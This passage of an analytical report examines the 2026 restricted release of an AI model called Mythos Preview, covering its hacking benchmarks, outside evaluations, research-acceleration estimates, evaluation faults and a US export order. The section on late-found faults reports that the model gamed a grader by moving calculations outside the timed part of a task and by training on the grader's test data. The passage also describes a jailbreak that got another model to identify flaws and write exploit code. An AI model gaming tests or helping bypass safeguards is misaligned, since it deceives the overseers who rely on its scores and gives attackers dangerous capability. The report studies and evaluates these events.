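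#### The restricted release

The second signal was the model's hacking ability. Anthropic found that, with little human help, the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working programs to exploit them.

Standard benchmarks were of limited use because the model was too capable for them. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, it solved all 35 challenges Anthropic ran in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

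A test on the Firefox browser was more informative. Opus 4.6 had earlier turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic built a test from 50 groups of crashes and gave each model five attempts at each group, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview did far better than the older models, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so it might have found one trick and reused it. Anthropic removed both flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably.

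Outside testers also had an early checkpoint before the announcement. It completed a simulated company-network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted software).

On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software so they could use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction. The company monitored these users for misuse but did not block their requests, because blocking would have interfered with their defensive work.

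Under the restriction, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model and offered the partners up to \$100 million in API credits. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that about 50 companies have access and that some critics called the restrictions overblown or a publicity move.

#### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute published its first results within days. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus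 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

The institute clearly stated the limits of its test. The range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results showed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. It could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. That failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. Performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced better results.

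In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint, the one Anthropic's partners were using, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that ability doubled. If the two were equally good and luck alone decided which attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is some evidence that it was stronger. The case that Mythos Preview was above trend did not depend on the difference between the two checkpoints.

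The broadest estimate came on 11 June in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

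Even the low end of the estimate for Mythos Preview is above the trend, so the index confirms a jump. The wide interval leaves the size of the jump very uncertain. The index mostly covers exploit development, which mattered in the dispute over Anthropic's claims.

#### Why people disagreed about the jump

Some of the disagreement arose because two checkpoints had the same name. Several groups had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The April version was much stronger. People could therefore correctly read the early scores as showing that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, even though this was not true of the model Anthropic had restricted. Stating the checkpoint beside every score would have avoided much of this argument.

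Saturated benchmarks made the confusion worse. Scores were near the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare the two models, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable scores. In ExploitGym, a model has to use each of 898 real flaws to run code of its own choosing, but the benchmark's creators think only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. A reader who took 100% as the maximum would think the best models had much more room to improve than they do.

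Other sceptics argued more convincingly that Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them, but had weaker evidence for the leap in finding them.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, let Mythos Preview examine their code. It reported one minor flaw and four false positives. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

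Epoch AI interprets the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl is a poor test for comparing strong tools. It is among the most heavily audited programs, and several AI tools had already scanned it. If only one or two flaws remained, an excellent model and a good one would both find almost nothing. The AISLE result has a different weakness, since recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

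The evidence on the other side was just as hard to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This fits both a large improvement in the model and a large increase in spending on the search for flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's response to the apparent jump, gave companies money to look for flaws, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Anthropic had therefore changed the data that others would use to check whether the jump was real.

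To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget on the same code. No benchmark with room left for improvement measured flaw-finding this way. Exploits are easier to test because a grader can run one and see whether it works. Nobody knows how many flaws an unexplored program contains, so even a long list of discoveries can't be turned into a score.

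The security company XBOW compared models directly and found, according to The Decoder, that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But when XBOW took cost into account, giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often worked as well or better. An attacker with enough money could therefore make up some of the difference with a model already on sale, which reduces the benefit of restricting Mythos Preview.

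Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save human time and so could matter a great deal in practice, but they are a smaller advance than the one Anthropic announced. I think the exploit evidence alone justifies the restriction, because many known flaws go unfixed for a long time and a model that turns them into working attacks is dangerous even if it never finds a new one.

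#### Faster progress in AI research

Anthropic also had to explain a second above-trend result. If AI models speed up the research that produces better models, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one.

To check whether its models were improving faster than before, Anthropic made its own version of Epoch AI's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model it chose as the start of the faster period. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so that model's score had a wide margin of error.

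Most of that range is above 2, so the measurement could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic instead based its conclusion on its explanation of what had caused the faster progress, which it supported with four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people responsible for the advances said AI had not helped them much. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public because the details are secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

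It also pointed out that the slope measures past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. This is correct, but it leaves that contribution unknown, so it is no reason for reassurance.

The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Because research also needs computing power, Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. The staff's estimates are unreliable, given how badly developers judged their own speed in METR's trial, but the conclusion would change only if the estimates were far too low.

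Anthropic followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller or different than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

A survey of 18 staff supported the same conclusion, though less clearly than the survey for Opus 4.6. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had after the previous survey, but this time it kept the original answers, which makes them more useful as evidence.

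Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR's later assessment inside the company gave good evidence that the faster progress was more than a single step, but pace alone can't show how much of the progress came from AI rather than people.

#### Faults found late

Anthropic acknowledges that late in the process it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. It had also risked relying too much on monitoring the model's reasoning traces.

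The system card describes several faults of this kind. A bug had limited some tests to 200,000 tokens, even for models that can handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores did not change its conclusions. On Cybench, the grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. Both faults lowered scores, so they could have hidden a jump or, if they affected only the older models, exaggerated one.

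The harness could also have misled a monitor. In one task, a model has to make a small program for AI chips run faster. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 399-fold speed-up. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. On this task, changing the harness increased the speed-up more than changing the model did.

Reading the transcripts exposed two forms of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one, the model moved its calculations outside the timed part of the program. In the other, it found the grader's test data and used it for training. Anthropic excluded these runs, and people checked all the top scores by hand.

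### The US order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, but only to trusted partners. If someone could completely bypass Fable 5's safeguards, any user could get the hacking ability Anthropic was trying to restrict.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

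Much less is public about the government's reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government had not published the order, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

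According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government issued the order after learning of their report. Public sources don't establish what tests the government ran before it acted, or whether it had other evidence.

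Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the same demonstration. This is a good control and a quick one, since the company already had a preliminary version on the day of the order. If the result is right, the report showed a gap in the safeguards but no new dangerous ability. The control doesn't rule out that the same jailbreak, or a better one, could bring out more of the model's abilities.

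The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off access to both models for all customers worldwide. A user verification system built in advance might have allowed a much narrower cutoff, just as early work on safeguards had limited the burden of Anthropic's own precaution a year earlier.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The Miami Herald reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards before the controls ended. It quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with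 Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

In his statement, Lutnick didn't say whether the original concern was justified. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The government may have lifted the order because the new classifier had removed a real danger, or because the danger had been small from the start. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use the case to judge how well the government weighs an uncertain warning.

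### How long action and confirmation took

Some of the dates below are approximate, because companies rarely publish the day they first saw a suspicious result. The count starts with internal use on 24 February for the restricted release of Mythos Preview, and with the models' release on 9 June for the US order.

| Action | Days from signal to action | Days from action to confirmation |
|---|---|---|
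| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Not published, but in place at launch | Still unconfirmed after about nine months |
| High-risk safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Not published, but in place at launch | None published, and still unconfirmed for GPT-5 after 21 days |
| 24-hour review of Mythos Preview | Not published | Serious incidents emerged within 42 days of internal use |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | About 42 | A few days for the UK institute's first results, 65 for Epoch AI's estimate |
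| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 3 | No public confirmation, controls lifted after 18 days |
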